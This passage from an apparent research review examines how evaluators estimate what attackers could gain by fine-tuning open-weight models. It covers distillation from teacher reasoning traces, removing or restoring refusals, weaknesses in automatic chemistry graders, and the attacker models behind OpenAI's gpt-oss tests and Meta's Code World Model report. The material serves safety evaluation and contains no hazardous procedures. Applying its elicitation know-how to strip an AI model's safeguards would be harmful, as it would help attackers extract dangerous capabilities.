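The difference between storing and retrieving a fact should apply to any subject, because it comes from how these models learn to predict text. Training on raw documents is therefore a weak imitation of what a capable attacker would do. On the Wikipedia questions, the student model scored 15.9% after training repeatedly on the source material and 66.3% after training on varied study texts made from the same material. This makes it more likely that the Deep Ignorance attack understated how much knowledge a determined attacker could restore.

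The size of that gap is less certain. Llama had probably seen the Wikipedia articles in its original training, and some of the improvement may have come from making half-stored facts easier to retrieve. A model whose developer had filtered out a subject would have fewer half-stored facts about it. The experiments with invented biographies show that varied text can also teach completely new facts, but those models were small and trained on little else. Yang (2026) still calls learning from small, specialised collections "highly data-inefficient" in *Continually self-improving AI*.

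The tests also measure a simpler kind of knowledge than a laboratory worker needs. Most of the questions ask for something stated in a document, such as a date or an event in a story. On the full set of finance questions, which includes calculations and reasoning, the best trained student scored 26.8%, while the untrained student scored 44.4% when given the documents. Working out why an experiment failed depends even more on reasoning, and on practical experience that is often missing from documents. Training on a teacher's worked reasoning might supply some of what is missing, but none of these comparisons tests that on a laboratory task.

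The harmless-text experiments also don't show how well a teacher would handle hazardous source material. They used continued pretraining, whereas Wallace and colleagues used their biology data for reinforcement learning. An evaluator therefore can't use the curve from 265 stories and articles to predict a danger score from the number of biology tokens. That prediction would require a curve from students trained on biology with the evaluator's own training method.

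## What a model learns from another model's written reasoning

A student model that has learned every fact in a protocol may still be unable to work out why the protocol failed. Evaluators can try to teach it this skill by training it on a teacher model's written reasoning. The student may learn a method from that reasoning or only imitate the teacher's style.

### Solving the problem or explaining the answer

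A teacher model can write a reasoning trace by solving the problem itself, or it can see the answer first and write steps that lead there. Suppose the problem is to find how many grams of table salt are needed to make 250 ml of salt water with 0.4 moles of salt per litre, where one mole of salt weighs 58.4 g. A teacher model that solves the problem might write, "250 ml is a quarter of a litre, and a quarter of 0.4 is 0.1, so we need 0.1 moles, or 5.8 g."

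A teacher model that has seen the answer might write, "A flask this size needs about a tenth of a mole, and a tenth of 58.4 g is 5.8 g." Both statements are true, but the teacher could have worked out the tenth of a mole by dividing the answer, 5.8 g, by 58.4 g. A student model can't do that in a test because it doesn't have the answer.

The risk is greater when the answer key is wrong. If the key gives 23.4 g, the right amount for a full litre, the teacher can reach that answer by multiplying 0.4 by 58.4 and ignoring the volume. A teacher that solved the problem without the key would normally get 5.8 g, and the mismatch would expose the error.

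Researchers often have the teacher model solve each problem and keep only the traces that reach the known answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) describes doing this for 18 datasets, with 20,000 training examples for each. This filter removes mostly hard problems. If half the problems are hard, and the teacher solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, only 18% of the remaining traces are for hard problems. Hard problems may be the most valuable ones in a specialist subject, so it is tempting to show the teacher the answers.

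Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer steers a trace. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and a trace of $T$ tokens, one of their measures is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[H(r_t \mid Q, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})\right]$$

where $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token, $r_t$. A high value means that the model is much surer what to write when it can see the answer.

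Telling the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end made this worse. Slightly fewer words from the answer appeared in the traces, but the measure rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on the researchers' scale. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear. The measure fell to 33.3 when the teacher first outlined the kinds of steps it would take, such as planning or checking, without giving any results.

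The researchers also trained students on 16,000-example sets of chat requests and had a model judge the results. They did this with two different teachers:

| How the teacher wrote the reasoning | Qwen3-Max | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the answer, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Without the answer, best of three attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| With the answer | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| With the answer, told to hide it | 45.5 | 36.9 |
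| With the answer, outline first | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Same, with a teacher trained to write outlines | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Simply showing the teacher the answer lowered scores by only one or two points compared with a single fresh attempt. Peng and colleagues report a much larger loss on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% before training and 33.3% after training on reasoning written with the answer in view. They attribute the loss both to the traces, which proceed confidently to an answer the teacher already knows, and to the lack of comparable mathematics in the training data. The AIME comparison doesn't include a student trained on fresh solutions, so it can't fully separate the two causes. A student trained on the best outline-based traces scored 44.2%, which suggests that the way the teacher wrote the traces accounts for some of the loss.

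Normann and colleagues found a similar problem in records of security-tool use, where the best student learned from a teacher that hadn't seen the solution. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because the student writes its own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues used this method with o3's planted errors.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged reasoning traces to find out which parts a student model needs. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, had correctly solved 4,618 mathematics problems in long traces that backtrack after mistakes. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which normally writes much shorter solutions.

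The researchers trained a separate copy of the student on each version of the data. To damage the content, they replaced digits at random, so a trace might contain 1 + 1 = 3, or used traces that ended in wrong answers. To damage the order, they had another model divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the final write-up of the solution intact in these versions.

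| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |

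(The paper prints 56.7 as the untrained student's average, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Shuffling the steps removed most of the 12-point improvement, even though each step was as correct as before. Traces with wrong final answers preserved about three quarters of the improvement. When trained on fully or partly shuffled traces, the student began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

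Li and colleagues' conclusion that the content of individual steps has little effect is a little too strong. A trace can reach a wrong answer through one slip near the end, so many of the "wrong" traces may have been mostly right. When every digit was random, the student failed almost completely, presumably because it had learned to write random digits. The small gap between training on traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones is also uncertain, because most of the 3.2-point difference in the averages comes from three problems on AIME, which has only 30.

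Much of the improvement probably came from skills that the student already had. On one set of olympiad problems, untrained models did about as well with the best of 2 to 16 attempts at each problem as the trained models did with one. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from training. Training on long traces seems to make a model more reliable at problems it can sometimes solve, but to help much less with problems it can't solve at all.

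### From mathematics to facts and bench work

A student model can learn from a reasoning trace with arithmetic errors because it already knows arithmetic. Random errors are also inconsistent with one another, so they don't teach it a particular wrong sum. Both protections are weaker in subjects where the trace is supposed to supply facts the student lacks.

For example, a trace about a failed loaf might read, "The dough has barely risen after three hours at 18 °C. It should have doubled by now, so I'll check the yeast and then the salt." If the teacher model has the wrong figure of nine hours for doubling at that temperature, its trace will be just as orderly but end with the conclusion that nothing is wrong. A student model without the correct figure can't fix this error. It may learn to check the expected rising time first, which is good practice, and then use the wrong figure.

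A rough calculation shows why the subject matters. Suppose a question requires three facts, the student knows each with independent probability $k$, and it combines them correctly with probability $r$. Its chance of answering correctly is

$$P = r k^3$$

As an invented example, $k$ might be 0.98 in school mathematics. Improving the student's reasoning from $r = 0.5$ to $r = 0.9$ then raises its score from 47% to 85%. In a specialist subject with $k = 0.6$, the same improvement raises the score only from 11% to 19%, so a student could learn to reason much better and still fail most questions. Increasing $k$ to 0.9 while leaving $r$ at 0.5 would raise the score from 11% to 36%.

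The closest evidence from Li and colleagues comes from testing their students on general knowledge. After training on 17,000 correct QwQ traces about mathematics and coding, the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, rose from 74.1% to 78.4%. Training on traces from another teacher, DeepSeek-R1, lowered it slightly to 73.0%. In both cases, the student's score on a set of school science questions stayed within half a point of the original 49.4%. Training on reasoning therefore did little for factual knowledge. The researchers didn't give these tests to the students trained on damaged traces, so the results don't show what false facts in a trace would do.

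Hands-on lab experience is even harder to supply through traces. A trace can teach a student to list possible causes of a failed experiment and look for evidence against each, but it can't describe what a badly mixed sample looks like unless the teacher or its sources contain that information. As with hacking, the student's starting skill also matters. Since gpt-oss already wrote long reasoning, it would probably gain less from the structure of a teacher's traces than Li and colleagues' student did.

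### Copying the manner without the knowledge

An earlier study of what students learn from stronger models had much less encouraging results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students did no better than before on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse.

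The student models learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the student both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong.

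Training on a narrow task worked better than training on broad conversations. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, similar to those in a test called Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score on that test from 20 to 27, while training on the broad conversations lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The test requires an exact match, so part of the rise may come from practice at giving short answers, and part of the fall may come from a chatty style.

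Reasoning distillation, or training a student model on a teacher's reasoning traces, has been far more successful since 2025. Li and colleagues trained a student on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. The student learned more than the teacher's style, because style alone doesn't produce correct answers to competition problems.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a better starting model helps more than additional imitation data, and Li and colleagues started with a much better one. Their training was also narrow, and its traces included the intermediate work that a finished chat answer leaves out. Neither study gives much reason to expect a few thousand traces to fill a large gap in knowledge. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the 2023 warning still applies to long written answers, especially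 if the judges aren't experts or the grader rewards the teacher model's vocabulary.

Student models can also copy a teacher's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic with more training, as they learned to refuse requests the way ChatGPT did. An evaluator who has removed a student's refusals could therefore restore them by training it on an ordinary teacher's output.

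### One teacher or several

If students readily copy a teacher's style, training on a single teacher might narrow what they write. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested this with about 13,500 general questions that already had human answers. A Llama 3.1 model answered all the questions for the single-teacher dataset. Llama and three models from other developers each answered a quarter of them for the multi-teacher dataset. The students were Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

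The researchers scored variety of wording out of 100, both within each answer and across different answers. The results for the larger student are from the experiment with medium-sized teachers:

| Source of training answers | 8B, within answers | 8B, across answers | 70B, within answers | 70B, across answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.1 | 55.1 | 78.1 | 58.4 |
| One teacher | 73.1 | 53.7 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
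| Four teachers | 75.5 | 53.0 | 77.4 | 58.9 |
| People | 76.6 | 52.1 | 80.6 | 61.5 |

Using four teachers prevented most or all of the loss of variety within answers. Across answers, it helped the larger student but not the smaller one, although these scores come from samples of only 100 answers. A separate measure of variety in meaning showed no significant differences. The single-teacher students mainly lost variety in wording, and the losses were small.

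The single teacher always came from the student's own model family, so the four-teacher version differed both in the number of teachers and in whether they all came from that family. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of diversity. A version with one teacher from a different family would have helped separate the two factors.

Their results on answer quality are less useful for this purpose. Llama-3.1-70B judged quality, and only on harmful requests. On disguised requests, the smaller student scored 4.39 out of 5 with one teacher and 4.10 with four. The larger student scored higher with one teacher than with four when the teachers were small (4.30 against 3.81), but lower when they were large (3.69 against 4.16). The judge could also give a well-written refusal a high score, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the students knew the subject.

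The choice of teachers also affected refusals, although the training questions were ordinary. Before training, 38% of the smaller student's answers to disguised requests were seriously harmful. After training, the share rose to 66% with one teacher and 59% with four. This is another reason to remove refusals before comparing teachers.

Loss of variety matters most when an attacker can try many times. If a student model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success, but if it makes the same attempt every time, its chance stays at 20%. Variety of wording is a poor measure of variety in attempts, because ten differently worded answers can all propose the same solution.

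### A better teacher may not produce a better student

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's traces. They repeated the process three times and averaged the results. A teacher's own score was only weakly related to its students' scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.23, and its size was almost unrelated. The table shows six of the teachers and two of the students:

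| Source of traces | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-7B after training | Qwen-3-14B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 35.2 | 54.1 |
| Random choice from all 11 teachers | | 45.7 | 70.2 |
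| Traces chosen to suit the student | | 53.2 | 78.6 |

For all five students, a random mixture of teachers scored slightly below the average of the 11 single-teacher results. Choosing the most suitable trace for each problem did much better, and for four of the five students it beat the best single teacher.

To choose them, Yang and colleagues looked for traces that would surprise the student without being foreign to it. Suppose a trace says, "The dough needs more water." At the last word, the student might give "flour" a 70% probability and "water" 8%, which makes "water" its second choice. The word is unexpected, but the student had considered it. "Patience" might have a probability of 0.01% and be its 400th choice. The researchers divide each trace's total rank by its total surprise:

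$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the student gives to token $k$. Lower is better. For this one word, "flour" would score 2.8, "water" 0.8 and "patience" 10.9, so the measure prefers "water".

Across the 11 teachers, this measure had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' later scores. That figure may be somewhat too high, because it drops to 0.70 if the researchers cap ranks at 50 instead of 100. Surprise alone had a correlation of only 0.49. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) nevertheless recommends the teacher whose wording is most predictable to the student. It measures predictability on rephrased questions, while Yang and colleagues measured it on whole solutions, so both findings could be right.

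Other recent work also distinguishes correct traces from useful ones. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) favours correct traces in which the student could plausibly have written every step itself. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the student the first part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can complete it.

All these selection methods favour traces that build on what the student can nearly do already, which suits mathematics. In a factual subject, the most valuable sentence in a trace might be one the student would never have written, such as one naming an ingredient it has never encountered. An evaluator who selected traces by familiarity might discard the trace containing that sentence.

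### What an evaluator should vary and measure

The choice of teacher deserves the most attention because it can change the result so much. With the same 5,000 problems, Qwen-2.5-7B scored from 35.2 to 52.0 depending on which teacher wrote the solutions. An evaluator who uses only the most capable teacher could miss much of what an attacker might achieve with a weaker but more suitable one. It would be better to try several teachers separately on a small set, including one from outside the student's model family, and then compare the best teacher's solutions with a same-sized mixture from several teachers.

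To find out whether Li and colleagues' result holds in a subject such as biology, the evaluator could extend the control with false data to four copies of the student, one pair for true facts and one for false. In each pair, one copy would get the steps in order and the other would get them shuffled. Suppose the student starts at 30 and the copies score as follows:

| | Steps in order | Steps shuffled |
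|---|---|---|
| True facts | 42 | 37 |
| False facts | 36 | 31 |

Here true facts add 6 points and good order adds 5. If the subject behaved like mathematics, the copy trained on false facts in good order would score nearly as high as the best copy. The traces should be long enough to include some mistaken steps. When Li and colleagues trained their student model on short solutions to mathematics problems, its score on one test fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Adding a fifth copy, trained on the same questions and answers without the reasoning, would show how much the traces add.

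One overall score can't show what the student model has learned. Short closed-book questions can test which facts it knows, and harder problems that supply the necessary facts can test its reasoning. The evaluator should also compare the student's results on a single attempt with its results over many attempts, to see whether training made it more reliable or let it solve new problems. For long answers, experts should grade the claims without knowing which model wrote them.

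The method in *Beyond Imitation* could help find missing facts. If a student can't diagnose the flat loaf from the description alone but succeeds once the trace includes how long dough takes to rise at 18 °C, it probably lacked that fact.

Evaluators also need to report the student, teacher, amount of data and training method together. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the student's limits or an unsuitable teacher. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey of 150 papers, finds that the field has no common language for connecting these details.

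## Grading chemistry answers when the grader was built from model answers

Expert grading of a student model's long written answers is expensive. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) spent over $20,000 to have chemists compare 120 pairs of answers. For the rest of the study, they used two automatic graders, both built from other models' answers. Their main result is that capability can pass from a stronger model to a weaker one through training data, but how much seems to pass can depend heavily on the grader.

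### Counting keywords and comparing parts

The keyword grader comes from earlier work. Its designers had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet write many answers to each task, then listed the technical terms that came up often, such as temperatures, pressures and ingredients. An answer earns a point for each listed term it mentions, in any of several wordings.

A grading list for bread might include 24 °C, 90 minutes and 70% hydration. An answer containing all three could earn every point even with the baking step before the rise.

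The comparison grader first uses a language model to identify three or four goals that all the reference answers share. For bread, these might be mixing, rising, shaping and baking. An unsafeguarded Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the tested answer with each reference answer on each goal for accuracy, detail and the order of steps. The reference answers come from unsafeguarded versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They don't have to be correct, because they only provide a fixed standard for comparison. The final score runs from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

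### Agreement with experts

The chemists judged which answer in each pair would be more useful to a novice, and how strongly they preferred it. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared these judgements with the results from both graders and from the simple rule of always choosing the longer answer. They also planted mistakes in good answers and measured how many lowered the score.

| Method | Agreement with experts | Rank correlation with experts | Planted mistakes that lowered the score |
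|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 88% | 0.54 | 50.9% |
| Keywords | 75% | 0.32 | 10.5% |
| Longer answer | 72% | 0.43 | Not tested |

The keyword grader's 3-point lead over the length rule amounts to about four pairs out of 120, which could easily be chance. The keyword grader did worse than the length rule on rank correlation, which takes the strength of the preference into account. The comparison grader's 13-point lead over the keyword grader amounts to about 16 pairs, which is much less likely to be chance.

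The 88% figure comes from comparing the two answers directly, but the study's scores come from comparing each answer with references. The researchers also revised the grader's instructions after the expert trial, partly in response to the chemists' comments. This probably matters little, since the original version agreed with the experts 87% of the time. In 76 of the 120 pairs, the answers came from different models, which may have made the better one easier to spot.

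Kaunismaa and colleagues don't report how often two chemists agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how close 88% is to the best possible result. Agreement between experts can be low. In a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing research reports agreed on the better one only 58% of the time, while a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time.

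### Mistakes that the graders miss

For the planted mistakes, the researchers had GPT-4.1 alter details such as temperatures, solvents and the order of steps. They used six levels of subtlety and avoided the subtlest changes, because many of those were arguably not errors at all. (OpenAI's planted-error data had the same potential problem.)

The keyword grader penalizes a mistake only if the mistake removes a listed term. Suppose a bread recipe sets the oven to 60 °C, which is too cool to bake the loaf. The recipe loses one point if the correct oven temperature is on the list, the same as it would for leaving out a minor listed detail, and loses nothing otherwise.

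The comparison grader caught far more, but still missed about half of the planted mistakes. It missed more than a quarter of even the most obvious ones, such as a temperature of 250 °C that should have been 100 °C. These results came from the best of the four models the researchers tried as the judge. With the next best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 34.3% of the mistakes lowered the score.

Detecting a mistake doesn't guarantee a low score either, because the grader averages over the parts of a procedure. Suppose each part of a bread recipe is marked from 1 to 5. The recipe matches the references on mixing, rising and shaping, but gets 1 for baking where the references get 5. The differences are 0, 0, 0 and −4, which average −1, so the recipe scores 3 out of 8 even though the bread would be inedible. An evaluator who wants to know whether a procedure would work could report the worst part separately.

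The chemists rated 72% of the grader's written comparisons as good or better. They also found that it sometimes made numerical errors when correcting quantities, and that it made overly charitable assumptions in favour of the answer it preferred. Its reasoning was least stable when the answers were close in quality. When the researchers repeated a comparison, 76% of the grader's points agreed with those in other runs if the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 60% agreed if both came from Claude. This makes a small improvement from training especially hard to measure.

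### Correct procedures with few keywords

Kaunismaa and colleagues then tested both graders on procedures known to be good. They took harmless syntheses from a chemistry journal whose procedures experts check before publication, and for each article had a model write a question that the article would answer. They built the keyword lists and reference answers from model answers as before, then graded the articles as if a model had written them.

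| Source of the answer | Keywords found | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (weak model) | 39.6% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (strong model) | 82.1% | 2.6 |
| Published article | 40.4% | 4.6 |

By keyword count, the expert-checked articles scored no higher than the weak model's answers and only half as high as the strong model's. This is probably because the model answers used to build the keyword lists were often wrong, so a correct procedure didn't contain the expected terms. Some of the models' methods may also have been valid alternatives to the published ones.

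The researchers caution that this test probably exaggerates the keyword grader's faults. The journal's syntheses are research-level, and models are likely much worse at them than at the tasks in the main study. On easier tasks, the terms the strong model usually uses would more often be correct.

The comparison grader correctly ranked the articles first, but it gave DeepSeek-R1 3.9 on the journal questions, not far below the articles' 4.6. Either R1's answers were nearly as good as published procedures, which seems unlikely if models struggle with this material, or the grader couldn't fully tell them apart. Some of the articles may also have been in Gemini's original training data, which would have made them easier to recognise as correct.

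### When the student shares the teacher's vocabulary

Grading with a keyword list made from model answers becomes circular when the student model was trained on answers from the same model or a similar one. Terms the teacher model uses often go into the list, and the student learns to use them in training, so its score rises whether or not the terms are right. In this study, the keyword list, some of the reference answers and the student's training answers all came from Claude models.

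Suppose a teacher's bread recipes nearly always recommend a 30-minute rest before kneading, a second rise of an hour and a pinch of sugar to feed the yeast. A grading checklist built from those recipes would include all three, even though bread rises well without the sugar. A student trained on the recipes will mention all three, while a professional baker who uses a different method might mention only one.

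These clues come from the training data, unlike multiple-choice shortcuts, so a keyword grader built from the teacher model's answers directly rewards a student model for imitating the teacher's style.

To check for this, an evaluator could make a second list from procedures written by experts or by an unrelated model. If the student gains 20 points on the teacher's list but only 8 on the experts' list, much of its improvement probably comes from shared vocabulary. Since one list may be harder than the other, the evaluator should first check that models unrelated to the teacher score similarly on both.

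Model judges can have a related bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour student models trained on data from the judge or a related model. Its measure of favouritism averaged 23.6% when the same model wrote the data and judged the answers, and 8.9% when the writer and judge were different models from the same series.

Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a requirement, judges were more likely to pass it if it was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was much stronger when a judge compared two answers than when it checked one answer against a list, so a comparison grader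 needs an independent judge even more than a keyword grader does. Kaunismaa and colleagues used Gemini to judge a student model trained on Claude's answers, which avoids the most direct form of this bias.

### One student, two results

Researchers often express a student's improvement as performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a weak model and a strong one that the student has covered:

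$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}$$

A result of 0% means that the student is no better than the weak model, and 100% means that it has caught up with the strong one. For example, suppose a student finds 60% of the keywords on the journal questions and scores 1.2 on comparison. With the weak and strong models' scores from the table, rounded to whole percentages for keywords, it recovers

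$$\frac{60-40}{82-40} \approx 48\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1.2-0.8}{2.6-0.8} \approx 22\%$$

Although the student's answers are the same in both cases, training appears to have closed almost half the gap in the keyword result but less than a quarter in the comparison result.

The graders can give very different results. Under the formula, the published articles recover about 2% of the gap when graded by keywords and 211% when graded by comparison.

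The percentage also doesn't show how good the strong model is. A student that recovered the whole gap on comparison would score 2.6 out of 8 on the journal questions, still well below the reference answers. Recovering 22% doesn't mean that 22% of the student's procedures would work, because every procedure might have become slightly more detailed without any of them succeeding.

A small gap makes the result unstable because the gap is the denominator. The weak model's comparison score has a margin of error of 0.1. The invented student would have recovered 26% of the gap if the weak model's true score were 0.7, and 18% if it were 0.9. To limit this problem, Kaunismaa and colleagues left out tasks on which the strong model's lead was less than four times its standard error.

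### Adjusting for length

Longer answers usually scored higher with both graders. A longer answer has more chances to include a keyword, and the comparison grader tends to rate it as more detailed. On the task where the weak model's comparison score rose most steeply with length, 1,000 extra characters added 0.14 points. The researchers estimate that doubling the length of its answers on that task, from about 4,000 to 8,000 characters, could look like recovering 44% of the gap. At that rate, about 2,900 extra characters could account for the invented student's entire gain of 0.4 points.

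To prevent this, the researchers asked for answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. They did this in every experiment except an early test of how the amount of training data affects the result.

Length can sometimes reflect quality, though. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, apparently because they covered more of the required points. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). Those answers were only a few hundred characters long, so the result may not apply to full procedures.

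The size of the effect also varies with the test and the judge. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) deducts about 2.9 points per 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 on one medical test, and 7.8 on another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude preferred the shorter versions. An evaluator therefore can't reuse another study's length correction. Asking for answers of similar length is safer, although it could penalise a model that needs more space to describe a procedure properly.

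### How well newer judges match experts

Later studies in 2026 show fairly consistently that model judges are best able to replace experts when they can check a claim against a source. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) compared a model judge with a rule-based grader on data extracted from chemistry papers. Only one of the two matched the human verdict in 51 cases, and in 43 of those it was the model judge. The comparison grader had a similar advantage over keywords, but checking extracted data is an easier task because the correct values are in the paper.

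Judges also seem good at screening questions, which matters when a teacher model writes training data. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemistry experts and a model judge rated the same 600 questions, and the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. All 600 had already passed the model's own screening, so there were few bad questions to disagree about. The experts also rated 60 rejected questions without knowing the judge's decision, and their average score was the same as the judge's, 3.68 out of 5.

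A single piece of reasoning is harder to assess than a whole model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two researchers with chemistry training scored 60 reasoning traces about planning experiments. The correlations between their scores and the judge's were 0.86 and 0.92 for models' average scores, but 0.59 and 0.72 for single traces. The two researchers' scores for single traces correlated at only 0.65 with each other, so the judge was about as reliable as a second expert. Averaging over many answers cancels out random errors, which helps when ranking models but not when deciding whether one procedure is safe to ignore.

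A judge that ranks models well can still be badly wrong about absolute risk. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three experts score models' answers for how actionable the harmful content was. The judge roughly preserved the experts' order but scored the answers 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. If the danger threshold were 50, the judge would typically put an answer that the experts rated at 35 above it.

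Current models still have difficulty identifying errors in procedures. *LabCompiler* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on identifying the type of error in flawed laboratory protocols. The strongest general model was right only about 65% of the time.

Improving the grading criteria may help more than improving the judge. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on a set of difficult comparisons. The model-written criteria tended to cover format and length and omit whether a task was feasible. Writing criteria also takes less expert time than grading, because experts write them once for each task and can reuse them for every model.

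### Checking a judge against the laboratory

Experts can be wrong too, and a judge that agrees with them may rely on the same rules of thumb. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by carrying out the recipes. They tried to make each of eight harmless oxide materials under the same 30 sets of conditions, 240 attempts in all, and measured the purity of the products. They then gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of recipes for the same material and asked which would give the purer product.

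The model was right 72% of the time, and still right 68% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the material and its ingredients. Hiding the temperatures lowered its accuracy by about 14 points. So the model could do most of the task without those names, largely by choosing hotter recipes, which work better for most of these materials.

That rule fails for a material that forms only at low temperature. On the one such material in the set, the model chose correctly 62% of the time with full information but only about 25% with the chemistry hidden, far worse than guessing, so it evidently used some chemical knowledge to correct the rule. Its accuracy was 62% on the three materials that nobody had reported making before and 78% on the known ones, but seven materials are too few to be sure that novelty caused the difference.

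These recipes differed mainly in their heating conditions, so the test provides little evidence about whether a judge can spot a wrong ingredient or a missing step. Its method is still useful for checking a grader of hazardous answers, because nobody will carry out those procedures to see whether they work. An evaluator could first try the grader on harmless procedures with measured outcomes, including ones that failed, and hide different details to see which ones affect its scores. If the scores stay nearly the same when the target substance is hidden, a student could score higher by learning what procedures usually look like.

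## Two open-weight releases and their assumptions about attackers

Even a well-graded score applies only to the kind of attacker the evaluator imitated. For gpt-oss, OpenAI imitated a skilled, well-funded team that would retrain the model. Meta, by contrast, tested Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model for writing and analysing computer code, without retraining it. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated May 11, 2026, Meta assumed an attacker who is not an expert in developing language models.

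Both kinds of attacker are worth planning for. The American think-tank RAND (2026) argues that they call for different defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or state programme can work around such barriers, so raising its costs or its chance of getting caught may be more effective.

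### OpenAI's well-funded attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data on harmful subjects and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can retrain it extensively. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own teacher models and its most effective training methods.

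If an attempt as strong as OpenAI's doesn't reach the danger threshold, weaker attackers will probably fail too. A result above the threshold would have been harder to interpret, because it wouldn't have shown how many people could repeat the work. But the reassuring result applies only to attackers who are weaker than OpenAI in every way that matters. OpenAI's training methods were probably better than any attacker's, but a state weapons programme might have more biologists and much better data.

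The threat model also combines expert and novice attackers. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps novices, but Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that assembling some of their data sets probably took more expertise than a novice has. They think this helps estimate the upper bound on what a novice could gain. That is reasonable if the novice has to do the retraining, but an expert could retrain the model and share it, and a novice would then only need to download it.

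### Meta's non-expert attacker

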